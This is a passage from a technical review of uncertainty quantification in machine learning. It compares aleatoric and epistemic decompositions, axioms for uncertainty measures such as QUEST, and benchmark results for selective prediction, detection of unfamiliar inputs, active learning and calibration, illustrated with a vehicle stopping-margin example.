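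Jiménez and colleagues measured the effect on a curve that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. They built the reference distribution from 20 datasets with 10 networks each. With 100 training examples, the variance of the reference predictions was 0.041, while the disagreement within a deep ensemble of 10 was 0.007. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004. Training each member on its own resample of the data did not eliminate the difference. On the left of the curve, the ensemble failed to follow the oscillations, but its noise estimate included the resulting error and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. More data reduced its uncertainty there without correcting the error. They found the same problems on a real dataset, which they divided into 100 separate parts to imitate fresh samples.

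They advise users in safety-critical work to assess bias separately, combine several methods, and treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. Their own figures show that the last recommendation is unsafe for some methods. With 100 examples, two Bayesian approximations produced variances of 2.1 and 4.2, roughly 50 and 100 times the reference value. Credal sets do not remove bias either, since an envelope around networks that all predict 17 would be just as misplaced as their average. Jiménez and colleagues describe credal sets as more expressive but harder to compute and to fit into standard training.

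### Two names for many quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues object to the vocabulary of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for at least four quantities: the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after unlimited data, the entropy of the process that generated the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, and the average entropy of the model's current candidate distributions. Researchers use "epistemic" for the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the parameters, and the mutual information. Some of these quantities coincide in special cases, but in general they are distinct, and the paper argues that treating them as the same has led people to design and test methods on an unsound basis.

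On the uncertain road, the predicted probability of a skid is 4%, which has an entropy of 0.168 nats. The two candidate rates, 1% and 10%, have entropies of 0.056 and 0.325, with a probability-weighted average of 0.146. The standard split therefore reports 0.146 as aleatoric and the remaining 0.022 as epistemic. But unlimited data would reveal which rate is correct, so the irreducible uncertainty is either 0.056 or 0.325, never 0.146. If the rate is 10%, learning it almost doubles the uncertainty about the next stop, from 0.168 to 0.325.

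A defender can reply that the split is meant as an average. The expected fall in entropy is ⅔ × 0.112 − ⅓ × 0.157 = 0.022, exactly the epistemic term, but only if the weights of two thirds and one third are right. The disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone has grounds to trust the second-order distribution than about the formula. Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the split with their own measure of reducible uncertainty, the expected fall in loss from new data, which a team can compare with the actual fall after it collects the data.

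### Whether there is a ground truth

The skid rate on a particular surface has a true value, but the weights do not. Bengs and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth because it depends on the learner's assumptions and prior knowledge as well as on the data. Jürgens and colleagues accept that this applies to their own reference distribution, which changes with the network's architecture, loss and training algorithm, and which measures spread but not bias. For a single prediction, they seem to be right.

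Over many predictions, however, data can show that some claims about epistemic uncertainty are false. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that reports a 50% chance that a patient needs a cast. The X-rays with this prediction may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell them apart. These two situations look identical with one label per image, but with two independent labels per image, the labels disagree half the time in the first situation and never in the second.

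The same test works for the skid rate. Suppose the model reports 4% for 10,000 surfaces, and a vehicle makes one stop on each. About 400 stops will end in a skid, whether every surface has a rate of 4% or two thirds have a rate of 1% and the rest 10%. If the vehicle makes two stops on each surface, about 16 surfaces will produce two skids in the first case and about 34 in the second. The difference of 18, divided by 10,000, is 0.0018, which is the variance of the second-order distribution in the second case.

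Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if the mixture it predicts matches the mixture of true distributions among all inputs that receive the same prediction. They prove that its aleatoric estimate then equals the true average noise over those inputs, with no assumptions about how the data arise. Two labels per input are enough to split aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using the Brier score, and more labels give a closer approximation to the full property. Higher-order calibration is the strongest reply to the critics because it lets a team test the split on any model, including an ensemble. However, the test covers only the variation among inputs that the model treats alike, which is narrower than the word "epistemic" suggests.

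Their theory and experiments cover only discrete labels, but part of the idea carries over to regression. Half the average squared difference between two independent outcomes for the same input equals the noise variance. For the networks that all predict 17 metres, this check would give a variance of 1 instead of the reported 10, which would expose the bias. Two laser readings of one scene wouldn't work because they share the same true distance, so they aren't independent outcomes. A test track can repeat a stop under nearly identical conditions, but on the road, as with most health outcomes, each case usually happens only once.

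## Which properties an uncertainty measure should be required to have

Repeated outcomes cannot show which formula should turn a second-order distribution into a number, even though they can show that the distribution is wrong. Some researchers therefore list axioms, which are properties that any sensible measure must have, and check each measure against them. In a 2025 preprint, Bülte and colleagues adapted earlier classification axioms to regression. Goring and colleagues then rewrote them in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*.

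### The axioms of Bülte and colleagues

Write Q for the second-order distribution, and TU(Q), AU(Q) and EU(Q) for the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that a measure assigns to it. There are six axioms:

- **A0.** TU, AU and EU are never negative.
- **A1.** EU(Q) = 0 if and only if Q puts all its weight on one predictive distribution, so that the model is certain which one is right.
- **A2.** EU(Q) is lowest for such a certain model and highest when Q has infinite variance.
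- **A3.** If two models are each certain of a predictive distribution, the one whose distribution has the larger variance has at least as large an AU.
- **A4.** Adding noise with an average of zero to the parameters, which is called a mean-preserving spread, raises EU and TU. A weak version requires only that they do not fall.
- **A5.** Adding a constant to the parameters, a location shift, leaves EU unchanged.

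The preprint assumes that predictions come from an exponential family, a class that includes the Gaussian, gamma and Poisson distributions. The version Bülte and colleagues published in August 2026 instead uses a general parametric formulation and presents the comparison of entropy and variance as one example. The results in the table are from the preprint.

| Axiom | Variance-based measures | Entropy-based measures |
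|---|---|---|
| A0 | Hold | Fail for AU and TU: entropy can be negative |
| A1 | Fail: the mean is known but the predicted variance is in doubt | Hold |
| A2 | Hold if the mean is a linear function of a parameter | Fail at the upper end: Pareto against inverse-gamma |
| A3 | Hold | Hold for Gaussians and some other families |
| A4, strict | Fail for EU and TU: doubt about the predicted variance grows | Fail for TU |
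| A5 | Hold if the mean is a linear function of a parameter | Fail: the predicted variances all rise by the same amount |

### The counterexamples

Differential entropy can be negative. For example, an exponential distribution with rate λ has entropy 1 − ln λ, which is −0.69 when λ is 2e. Bülte and colleagues object that a negative uncertainty has no natural interpretation, and that adding a constant would not help because entropy has no lower limit. This is a problem for expressing epistemic uncertainty as a share of the total, but not for ranking predictions.

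Variance fails both A1 and A4 because its epistemic term depends only on the predicted means. Changing two networks' predicted variances from 5 and 5 to 1 and 9 is a mean-preserving spread, but it leaves all three variance-based measures unchanged.

Whether entropy satisfies A4 depends on how one calculates the total. The preprint uses the entropy of a single distribution with the averaged parameters. Both pairs of networks average to a Gaussian with variance 5, so the total stays at 2.22 nats, which satisfies the weak version and violates the strict one. The more usual total is the entropy of the actual mixture. It falls from 2.22 to 2.15 nats, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, and so violates even the weak version.

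An example in which the outcome follows an exponential distribution with unknown rate λ shows that the entropy-based measure can violate A2. The example compares two second-order distributions for λ, a Pareto with infinite variance and an inverse-gamma with finite variance. A2 requires the Pareto to have the higher epistemic uncertainty, but the entropy-based values are 0.37 for the Pareto and 0.52 for the inverse-gamma.

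This counterexample is less damaging to entropy than it looks, because the variance-based measure gives the same "wrong" order by a much wider margin. The mean outcome is 1/λ, so the very high rates in the Pareto's long tail all correspond to mean outcomes close to zero. The variance of 1/λ is 0.07 for the Pareto and 8.4 for the inverse-gamma. The table lists variance as passing only because the proposition is limited to families whose mean is a linear function of a parameter, and 1/λ is not linear in λ.

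The preprint's proof for entropy under A3 also has a gap when a family has two free parameters. It covers only cases in which one distribution has larger values of every parameter, with the gamma family as an example. But a gamma distribution with shape 1 and scale 5.2 has a variance of 27 and an entropy of 2.65, while one with shape 4 and scale 2.5 has a smaller variance, 25, but a larger entropy, 2.94.

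### Whether a location shift should matter

In the counterexample to A5, the mean is known and the predicted variance is uniformly distributed over a range. Moving that range from 0.5–1.5 to 4–5, without changing its width, lowers the entropy-based epistemic uncertainty from 0.0226 to 0.0010. Bülte and colleagues call this fall counterintuitive because the candidate distributions' variances are as spread out as before.

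Whether they disagree as much depends on the application. Suppose the mean stopping margin is 3 metres. If the variance is between 0.5 and 1.5, the collision probability is between about 0.0011% and 0.71%. If the variance is between 4 and 5, the probability is between 6.7% and 9.0%. The first range spans a factor of about 650 and the second a factor of 1.3, so to someone who cares about ratios, it seems reasonable for epistemic uncertainty to fall. In percentage points, however, the second range is about three times as wide.

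Fishkov and colleagues tried a similar shift, moving predicted variances from between 1 and 2 to between 2 and 3. They expected every measure to rise, including the epistemic ones, which must not rise under A5. The epistemic measures instead fell or stayed the same, and Fishkov and colleagues considered staying the same the better result. Researchers therefore have different intuitions about this change, and an axiom can match only one of them.

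For classification, *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) defends A5 by arguing that epistemic uncertainty should measure only the state of knowledge, not the noise. It objects that the entropy-based measure, mutual information, can rise when the same spread of beliefs moves from the middle of the probability scale towards 0 or 1. For example, mutual information is 0.005 nats if a skid rate is equally likely to be 45% or 55%, but 0.026 nats if it is equally likely to be 1% or 11%. Both gaps are ten percentage points, but a safety engineer would probably care more about the second.

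### Levelling as a replacement for variance

Goring and colleagues object to ordering distributions by variance because some distributions, such as the Cauchy, have no variance, even though one Cauchy density can plainly be more concentrated than another. They also argue that the ordering is circular, since it almost guarantees that variance-based measures pass.

The charge of circularity is fair for A3. When a model is certain of its predictive distribution, its variance-based aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of that distribution, so this measure satisfies A3 by definition. A3 also requires any two distributions with equal variances to have equal aleatoric uncertainty, which rules out every measure that is not a function of the variance. But the axioms as a whole were not chosen to favor variance, because variance fails A1 and the strict form of A4.

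The replacement starts by defining two densities as spread-equivalent if, for every threshold t, the set of outcomes with density above t has the same size under both. Shifting a density, reflecting it, or cutting it into pieces and moving them apart gives a spread-equivalent density.

A levelling moves probability from a high-density region to a low-density one without making the second denser than the first. Goring and colleagues compare it to Robin Hood taking from the rich. A levelling may also replace the original density with a spread-equivalent one before the transfer.

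For example, suppose half the probability for a stopping margin is spread evenly between 4 and 6 metres and half between 14 and 16. Moving a fifth of the total into the gap between 9 and 11 metres is a levelling. The 90% highest density region grows from 3.6 to 5 metres, but the variance falls from 25.3 to 20.3. Goring and colleagues argue that variance moves in the wrong direction in such cases because spread should mean closeness to a uniform density. If the loss is squared error, though, variance is the right measure, since the expected loss of the best prediction has fallen.

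Goring and colleagues prove another characterisation of spread-equivalence to show that levelling does not simply build in their own measure. Two densities are spread-equivalent exactly when they are equally far from uniform within every band of density values, under every member of a broad class of divergences. This only partly answers the suspicion that it does, because distance from a uniform density ignores where the outcomes lie, just as volume does, and two densities are spread-equivalent exactly when their highest density regions have equal volumes at every level. Levelling is therefore about as close to volume as the original ordering is to variance. It also suits some other measures. For example, levelling never lowers differential entropy where it is finite, so entropy satisfies an A3 based on levelling without any restriction to special families.

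### The soundness theorem

In the rewritten axioms, A2 and A3 require that a levelling never lowers EU or AU. A mean-preserving spread is now a levelling that keeps the mean of the parameters, and a location shift is any move to a spread-equivalent density with a different mean. A1 requires a model that is certain to have zero EU but allows other models to have zero EU too.

Goring and colleagues prove that QUEST's aleatoric and epistemic measures satisfy all six rewritten axioms, with A4 in its weak form. The main step is to add up the probability of the outcomes in order from the densest to the least dense. After a levelling, the running total at any given volume is no higher than before, so reaching 90%, or any other level, takes at least as much volume. The measure that integrates over all levels also satisfies the strict form of A4 whenever the levelling is strict, but the volume at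 a single level does not, because a transfer entirely outside the region leaves its size unchanged.

QUEST's total measure fails both forms of A4. It multiplies the volume of the true density by a penalty for the gap between the model's forecast and the truth, so a model can lower its total uncertainty by becoming less certain. The paper's example, which starts from a model that is certain the standard deviation is zero, does not quite work. A standard deviation cannot be negative, so any uncertainty about it would raise its mean.

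Suppose the true distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has the right standard deviation but is almost certain that the mean is 3. At the 90% level, its total uncertainty is 88. If the model instead divides its belief equally between means near 0 and near 6, the average of those means is still 3, but the total uncertainty falls to 6.6.

Goring and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug", because a measure of total uncertainty should fall when a change of belief brings the forecast closer to the truth. To the objection that total uncertainty should rise with epistemic uncertainty, they reply that this assumes the two parts add up to the total, which should be derived rather than assumed. Total and epistemic uncertainty do fall together for a single model that learns reliably from growing data, but they can diverge when we compare a confident, mistaken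 model with a hesitant one.

The defence is coherent, but it changes what "total" means. A4 was written for measures of a model's own uncertainty, and QUEST's total also measures the model's error. The defence also weakens the case for axioms, since a supporter of entropy could equally call entropy's behaviour under A5 a feature.

### Passing one list and failing the other

The two lists share their labels and much of their wording, so a claim that a measure "satisfies A0–A5" is ambiguous.

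| Axiom | Original | Rewritten | Measures with different results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | EU is zero only for a certain model | EU is zero for a certain model, and may be zero for others | Variance and QUEST fail the original and pass the rewritten version |
| A2 | EU is highest when Q has infinite variance | A levelling of Q never lowers EU | Variance passes the original for Gaussians and fails the rewritten version |
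| A3 | More variance never means less AU | A levelling never lowers AU | Variance passes only the original; entropy passes the rewritten version in general |
| A5 | Adding a constant leaves EU unchanged | Any spread-equivalent rearrangement with a new mean leaves EU unchanged | Variance passes the original for Gaussians and fails the rewritten version |

Goring and colleagues acknowledge that QUEST fails the original A1. They suggest an alternative under which epistemic uncertainty is zero exactly when the possible parameters fill no volume. QUEST satisfies that version, while entropy and variance do not. The difference affects ordinary deep ensembles, because QUEST assigns them zero epistemic uncertainty no matter how much their members disagree.

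For A5, suppose a model knows the noise but not the mean distance to the vehicle ahead, and spreads its belief evenly between 18 and 22 metres. A second model spreads its belief evenly over two ranges, 10 to 12 metres and 30 to 32 metres. Both densities cover four metres in total at the same height, so the rewritten A5 requires equal epistemic uncertainty. But the variance of the mean is 1.3 for the first model and 100 for the second, and few drivers would accept that both models know equally much about the distance.

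A4 also depends on how the noise is defined. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper on classification, uses noise that averages zero at every starting value but may otherwise vary with that value. Such noise can split the first model's belief into two ranges, 17.5 to 18.5 metres and 21.5 to 22.5 metres. The variance of the mean triples to 4.1, but the 90% volume halves from 3.6 to 1.8 metres, so QUEST fails this version of A4. If the noise is independent of the starting value, as in the preprint's proof, the volume cannot fall.

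### What axioms can decide

Bülte and colleagues accept that their choice of axioms is ambiguous, and say that an obvious next step is to find a measure that satisfies all of them or prove that none exists. Such a measure is easy to construct for Gaussian forecasts, with the average predicted variance as AU, the variance of μ plus the variance of σ² as EU, and their sum as TU. It satisfies all six original axioms, including the strict form of A4, but it is meaningless because EU adds square metres to metres to the fourth power. In metres, the pair of networks with variances of 1 and 9 has an EU of 16, and the pair with means of 18 and 22 has an EU of 4. In units of ten metres, the values are 0.0016 and 0.04, so the order reverses.

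No axiom on either list refers to the harm an outcome would cause, and A3 prevents a measure from taking that harm into account. Forecasts A and C both have a variance of 25, so the original A3 would require them to have equal aleatoric uncertainty if one model could return both. A is also a levelling of C, so the rewritten A3 forbids any measure from rating C as more uncertain than A. Yet the collision probability is 4% under C and 2.3% under A. The CRPS restricted to margins below zero rates C as the most uncertain forecast, so it violates both versions of A3.

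A5 has a similar effect on epistemic uncertainty. A model may be unsure whether the average margin is 8 or 12 metres in one situation, and −2 or 2 metres in another. The uncertainty is equally large in both, but it affects whether the car should brake only in the second.

One can consistently argue that uncertainty and risk are different things, and that the consequences of errors belong in the decision and not in the measure. But then passing the axioms is no evidence that a measure is suitable for a safety decision. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a variance-based measure for classification that lets users give each label its own weight. Suppose the labels are a collision, a near miss and a safe stop, and the collision has four times the weight of each of the others. Aleatoric uncertainty is then highest when the collision has a probability of 44% and the others 28% each.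 The weighted measure therefore fails an axiom for classification that requires the maximum at equal probabilities, and the paper calls this failure "a feature, not a deficiency".

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) rejects the idea that researchers should choose uncertainty measures through axioms and argument. It argues that a measure follows from the choice of a model and a strictly proper loss, so variance's failure under A1 results from choosing squared error.

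They also agree with Bickford Smith and colleagues that uncertainty alone does not show whether a model is right. If an event has a probability of 70%, a model that assigns it 30% has exactly the same entropy as the true distribution. QUEST's aleatoric and total measures refer to the true distribution, but variance and entropy depend only on the model's predictions, and no axiom on either list requires a measure to reflect the model's error. Adding the plausible requirement that more data should lower a model's predictive uncertainty would not fix this. In a simulated classification task, Alamri and colleagues found that a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and that more data brought it closer to the truth while making it more uncertain.

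The axioms are still useful as checks. A supplier can use them to determine and state whether its measure can give a negative aleatoric uncertainty, or give zero despite disagreement about the noise. The axioms do not identify one measure as correct. In later work on kernel scores, Bülte and colleagues report that different kernels involve different trade-offs, and they offer guidance on choosing one for the task.

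## Whether the choice of measure changes results in tests

Because axioms do not single out one measure, researchers also compare measures by how well they perform on tasks. They usually compute every measure from the same trained model, so that only the formula differs. The standard tests are selective prediction, detection of unfamiliar inputs, and active learning.

### Three tests and the ideal score for each

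To test selective prediction, researchers sort the test cases by uncertainty and average the error over growing shares of them, starting with the most certain. They usually report the area under the curve of these averages, rescaled so that different models can be compared.

To test how well a measure detects unfamiliar inputs, researchers mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from another source and check whether the measure is higher for the second group. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

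In active learning, the researcher trains a model on a few labelled examples, uses the uncertainty measure to pick inputs from a large unlabelled pool, has them labelled, and retrains the model. The researcher repeats this cycle, tracking the error on a fixed test set and comparing it with the error when inputs are picked at random.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the ideal score for each test. For selective prediction, it is the expected loss on the input. For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it is the input's probability density under the unfamiliar source divided by its density under the familiar one. This ratio depends on neither the outcome nor the loss. For active learning with one label at a time, the ideal score is how much retraining with the new label is expected to reduce the model's error, averaged over the inputs the model will face.

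These scores can pick out very different inputs. The paper's example is a regression curve with a quickly oscillating region that has little noise, a region with few training points, and a very noisy region. The ideal score for selective prediction rejects the noisy region, while the ideal detector flags the sparse one. Active learning selects the inputs whose labels would help most, whichever region they are in.

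A good result in one test is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well in another. The paper also compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty, partly on the task of judging how old people look in photographs. There, the methods' rankings in detection and in active learning had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.31. Even choosing which inputs to label by their true excess error beat random choice by only 3% to 7.5% on the age data, and ordinary scores such as the entropy of the same network's prediction generally did better.

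Active learning can also depend on the size of the scores. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, points out that tests of when to call a supervisor only check how a score ranks fixed situations. Its method for collecting new demonstrations gives more weight to tasks with larger scores, and a task's score also has to drop once the robot has learned it.

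### Results for Gaussian ensembles

Fishkov and colleagues ran all three tests on deep ensembles whose networks output Gaussians. Total risk is the expected penalty of the forecast, Bayes risk is the part due to noise, and excess risk is the part due to the model. In the table, Bayes risk is an average over the individual networks, while total and excess risk are averages over all pairs of networks, with one network as the forecast and the other as the truth.

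| Test and measure | CRPS | Logarithmic | Quadratic | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction (lower is better): total | 0.318 | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.320 |
| Selective prediction: Bayes | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.357 |
| Selective prediction: excess | 0.339 | 0.397 | 0.514 | 0.325 |
| Unfamiliar inputs (higher is better): total | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.792 |
| Unfamiliar inputs: Bayes | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.714 |
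| Unfamiliar inputs: excess | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| Active learning (average rank, lower is better): total | 16.6 | 15.7 | 29.2 | 16.9 |
| Active learning: Bayes | 19.1 | 19.1 | 31.1 | 16.5 |
| Active learning: excess | 17.2 | 13.9 | 16.1 | 17.5 |

For selective prediction, Fishkov and colleagues recommend the total risk. Its four results differ by less than their standard deviation of 0.007, so the choice of scoring rule makes no detectable difference. That choice has a large effect on excess risk, where the results range from 0.325 to 0.514.

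The units of the scores probably explain much of this spread. If the networks' forecasts become twice as wide and their means move twice as far apart, typical errors double. The excess risk then quadruples under squared error, doubles under the CRPS, stays the same under the logarithmic score and halves under the quadratic score. The results get worse in that order, and a measure that falls as errors grow is a poor basis for deciding which predictions to accept.

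The logarithmic excess risk in this test is the average divergence between pairs of networks, not the better-known mutual information. The two can rank inputs differently, so mutual information would not necessarily do as badly as this measure, which scored only 0.397.

Averaging over pairs also makes the recommended total count disagreement twice. Under squared error, for example, it equals the average predicted variance plus twice the variance of the means. The ordinary total variance, which counts disagreement once, scored 0.327, compared with 0.320 for the recommended total. In theory the ordinary total is correct, but deep ensembles tend to understate epistemic uncertainty, and doubling the disagreement may partly correct for that. The gain from doubling is only about one standard deviation, so it could be chance.

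The detection test used images made of four handwritten digits, and the networks had to predict the four-digit number. The unfamiliar inputs came from several other datasets. Excess risk did best, correctly ordering about 82% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and averaged Bayes risk did worst, at about 71%. Switching between scoring rules changed the excess-risk results by at most about one percentage point. In this test, the choice between excess risk and Bayes risk therefore mattered about ten times as much as the choice of scoring rule.

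The active-learning results are less clear. Fishkov and colleagues ranked the measures against each other and against random selection, which had an average rank of 20.5. Two versions of the quadratic excess risk that replace the true distribution with a single Gaussian ranked best, averaging 12.6 and 13.4, followed by the logarithmic excess risk at 13.9. The standard deviations of these three ranks are 2.2, 3.9 and 1.3, so there is no clear winner.

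The quadratic score's ranks of around 30 for total and Bayes risk look suspicious. When a single Gaussian stands in for the ensemble, the quadratic Bayes risk orders inputs exactly as the other three rules do. If the procedure simply labels the most uncertain inputs, all four should choose the same ones. Yet the two quadratic versions ranked 30.3 and 31.8, while the corresponding versions for the other rules ranked between 16.5 and 21.5. The way the procedure handled negative numbers may be the cause. The quadratic Bayes risk is always negative, and the total risk is negative unless the networks disagree strongly. The excess risk, which did well, is never negative. Until someone explains the gap, these ranks are poor evidence against the quadratic score.

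### What Gaussian forecasts cannot test

When a single Gaussian replaces the ensemble, all four Bayes risks rank the inputs by the Gaussian's standard deviation alone. Selective prediction scores and AUROC depend only on this ranking, so the four risks must tie. When the Gaussian has the ensemble's mean and variance, all four score 0.327 in selective prediction and 0.777 in detection.

The same effect weakens the comparison even without the stand-in, because each network still returns a Gaussian and the averaged Bayes risks give nearly the same order under every scoring rule. Fishkov and colleagues found that rankings under different scoring rules were very highly correlated for total risk and Bayes risk, and differed substantially only for excess risk.

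These ensembles can produce a skewed or two-peaked forecast only when their networks disagree. With enough data from forecast C, the networks would all predict forecast A, and none of the measures could reflect the rare disaster. The close results for total risk therefore show that the choice of loss matters little for networks with Gaussian outputs. They provide very little evidence about mixture density networks, flows or binned models, which can represent B and C directly.

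### QUEST on skewed and two-peaked data

In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, Goring and colleagues chose three artificial data sources with different shapes: a Gaussian, a skewed distribution with one peak, and an equal mixture of two narrow Gaussians. They drew 1,500 points from each, trained an ensemble of 10 networks on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 500. Each network could output up to three peaks. They repeated everything 20 times.

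The Gaussian and two-peaked sources have the same mean and variance at every input, much like forecasts A and B. In the two-peaked source, the variance rises from 0.29 in the middle of the input range to 6.29 at the ends, only because the peaks move apart. Their widths stay the same, so the 90% highest density region is about 1.3 units long everywhere.

The model had to predict the most likely outcome. Its loss was the log of the true density at the true mode minus the log of the true density at its prediction, so predicting either of two equally high modes gave a loss of zero.

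When the measures were computed from the true density, ranking inputs by integrated volume gave better selective prediction on all three sources than ranking them by variance, entropy or single-level volume. Single-level volume did no worse than variance and entropy, and beat variance on the two-peaked data.

All the total measures included the gap between the model's forecast and the truth, which no real system has access to. The loss depends on the same gap, so this comparison favours measures that make good use of it. On the two-peaked data, the true volume hardly varies between inputs, so nearly all of the ranking by volume must come from the penalty for a wrong forecast.

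Goring and colleagues then repeated the test with the highest-likelihood network in place of the true density. The integrated volume fell behind its competitors on the two single-peaked sources and kept only a slight lead on the two-peaked source, while the single-level volume performed about as well as variance and entropy. This test is much closer to practice, and it supports the integrated volume, if at all, only for users who want the mode of a distribution with several peaks.

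All the measures did poorly on the Gaussian source, which Goring and colleagues attribute to a model that was more complex than the data required. The loss may be another reason. For a Gaussian it equals the squared error divided by twice the variance, so missing the mode by 0.5 gives a loss of 0.43 where the variance is 0.29 but only 0.02 where it is 6.29. Errors on very noisy inputs therefore produce some of the smallest losses, and a measure that rises with noise will tend to reject those inputs instead of the ones with high loss.

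There is also an unexplained minus sign in the paper's list of formulas. It gives the epistemic part of the variance measure as

−(E[p\*] − E[p̂])²

where the two terms are the means of the true density and of the model's forecast. The total is the sum of this and the true variance. The sign should be positive. If the true variance is 25 and the model's mean is off by 6 metres, the expected squared error is 25 + 36 = 61, whereas the printed formula gives −11, and the value keeps falling as the model gets worse.

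The results are unaffected if this is only a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, they put variance at a disadvantage, and QUEST's lead over it with the true density is partly an artefact. A further active-learning experiment is weak evidence for a misprint. It used the epistemic part of each measure to choose which points to label, and variance did about as well as entropy and QUEST. With the wrong sign, variance would have favoured points where the model's mean was already most accurate. The code is public, so other researchers can check which formula the experiments used.

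That experiment started with 200 labels, added 200 at a time up to 1,200, and used a fourth dataset in which a simulated agent steers around an obstacle. The similar results give no reason to switch to QUEST, but they are mildly encouraging for it because variance and entropy had access to the true density and QUEST's epistemic measure did not.

### Other outcomes and other losses

Bülte and colleagues tested their kernel-based measures on tasks such as solving differential equations, estimating depth from images and predicting the weather. They report that the measures work for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for active learning, but that no kernel was best for everything, just as no scoring rule was.

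The choice of loss makes a clearer difference in classification. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, compared measures based on the logarithmic, Brier and zero-one losses. They tested selective prediction with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained to recognise types of forest cover. Whichever of the three losses they used to judge performance, the total uncertainty derived from that loss did best, as their proof predicts. The benefit was largest for the zero-one loss.

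The benefit disappears with only two classes, because each forecast is then a single probability. All three total measures rise as that probability approaches one half, so they rank the inputs identically. The same happens with Gaussian forecasts that differ only in σ. Hofman and colleagues found little difference on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with ten classes, probably because the model usually gave substantial probability to only a few of them.

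The choice of measure had a larger effect on detecting unfamiliar photographs. The table gives the AUROC for the epistemic measures of a five-network ensemble trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar photographs | Logarithmic | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places (Places365) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

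The zero-one measure misses unfamiliar images that the networks all label the same way. But in active learning, Hofman and colleagues found that it worked best of the three on handwritten digits, clothing and several sets of medical images. Each experiment used only three runs, but the gaps in detection are about ten percentage points, far larger than the variation between runs.

### Costs, thresholds and rare harms

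None of these tests checks whether the accepted predictions are safe. Suppose a car receives three correct forecasts, A, B and C, equally often and may hand a third of its stops to the driver. All three have an expected squared error of 25, so a test based on squared error gives the same expected result whichever forecast's stops the car hands over. The collision rate among the remaining stops is 1.1% if the car hands over the stops with forecast C, 2.0% if it hands over those with A and 3.1% if it hands over those with B.

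A test based on the CRPS rewards the wrong choice. C has the lowest expected CRPS, so a measure with the best possible score on this test accepts C first and hands over A. Entropy and integrated volume would do the same. All three leave a collision rate of 2.0%, when 1.1% was achievable.

The standard results also average over every possible threshold, although a car or a hospital will use only one. A measure can have the better area under the curve and still be worse at the share of cases that the operator can defer. AUROC has the same weakness because it includes thresholds that would flag most ordinary inputs. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, some benchmarks also report how many familiar inputs a detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. This figure is closer to what an operator needs to know, but it still treats every missed input as equally serious.

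In active learning, average error gives little weight to rare conditions. Suppose one stop in a thousand is on snow, and the squared error is 100 on snow and 1 on other roads. Labels that cut the error on snow from 100 to 1 lower the average by 0.099. Labels that cut the error on other roads from 1 to 0.9 lower it by 0.100. A 10% cut in error on other roads therefore improves the average slightly more than a 99% cut on snow.

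Reporting the worst errors as well as the average would help. *Active Learning for Neural PDE Solvers* (2024) does this for networks that approximate physical simulations. Compared with random sampling, active learning reduced the average error by up to 71% and significantly reduced the worst-case error. But the worst case in such a test is only the worst among the conditions the researchers included, so a test set without snow can't be used to measure errors in snow.

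## How calibration and scoring test regression uncertainty

Selective prediction and the detection of unfamiliar inputs depend only on how a measure ranks inputs, so doubling every standard deviation a model reports would not change the results of either. Other tests compare the reported amounts of uncertainty and probabilities with actual outcomes, without reference to any particular decision. These tests either check calibration or use proper scoring rules, which are used here to grade forecasts, not to derive measures of uncertainty.

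### Calibration at every quantile

The most common definition for regression comes from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. A model is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a share p of the outcomes falls at or below the predicted p-quantile. To measure departures from this, a tester picks levels p₁ to pₘ, counts the share p̂ⱼ of outcomes below each predicted quantile, and adds up the squared gaps:

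calibration error = Σⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²

If a model reports forecast A for every stop while the true margins follow C, only 19% of the margins fall below A's median. A calibrated model would have 50% there, so this one clearly fails. Valentin's one-sided test accepted the same model because the test penalises only intervals that contain too few outcomes.

Kuleshov and colleagues also repair miscalibrated models by relabelling their quantiles. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the stated 95% quantiles, they become 80% quantiles. This lowered the calibration error of a Bayesian neural network on each of eight standard datasets, for example from 0.205 to 0.017 on one about cars. Deep ensembles without the repair had errors between 0.027 and 0.242.

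### How random uncertainty can pass

Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecast can ignore the input, always report the overall distribution of outcomes, and still be calibrated. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) found a more serious flaw: a model can pass a calibration test even if its uncertainty estimates are random.

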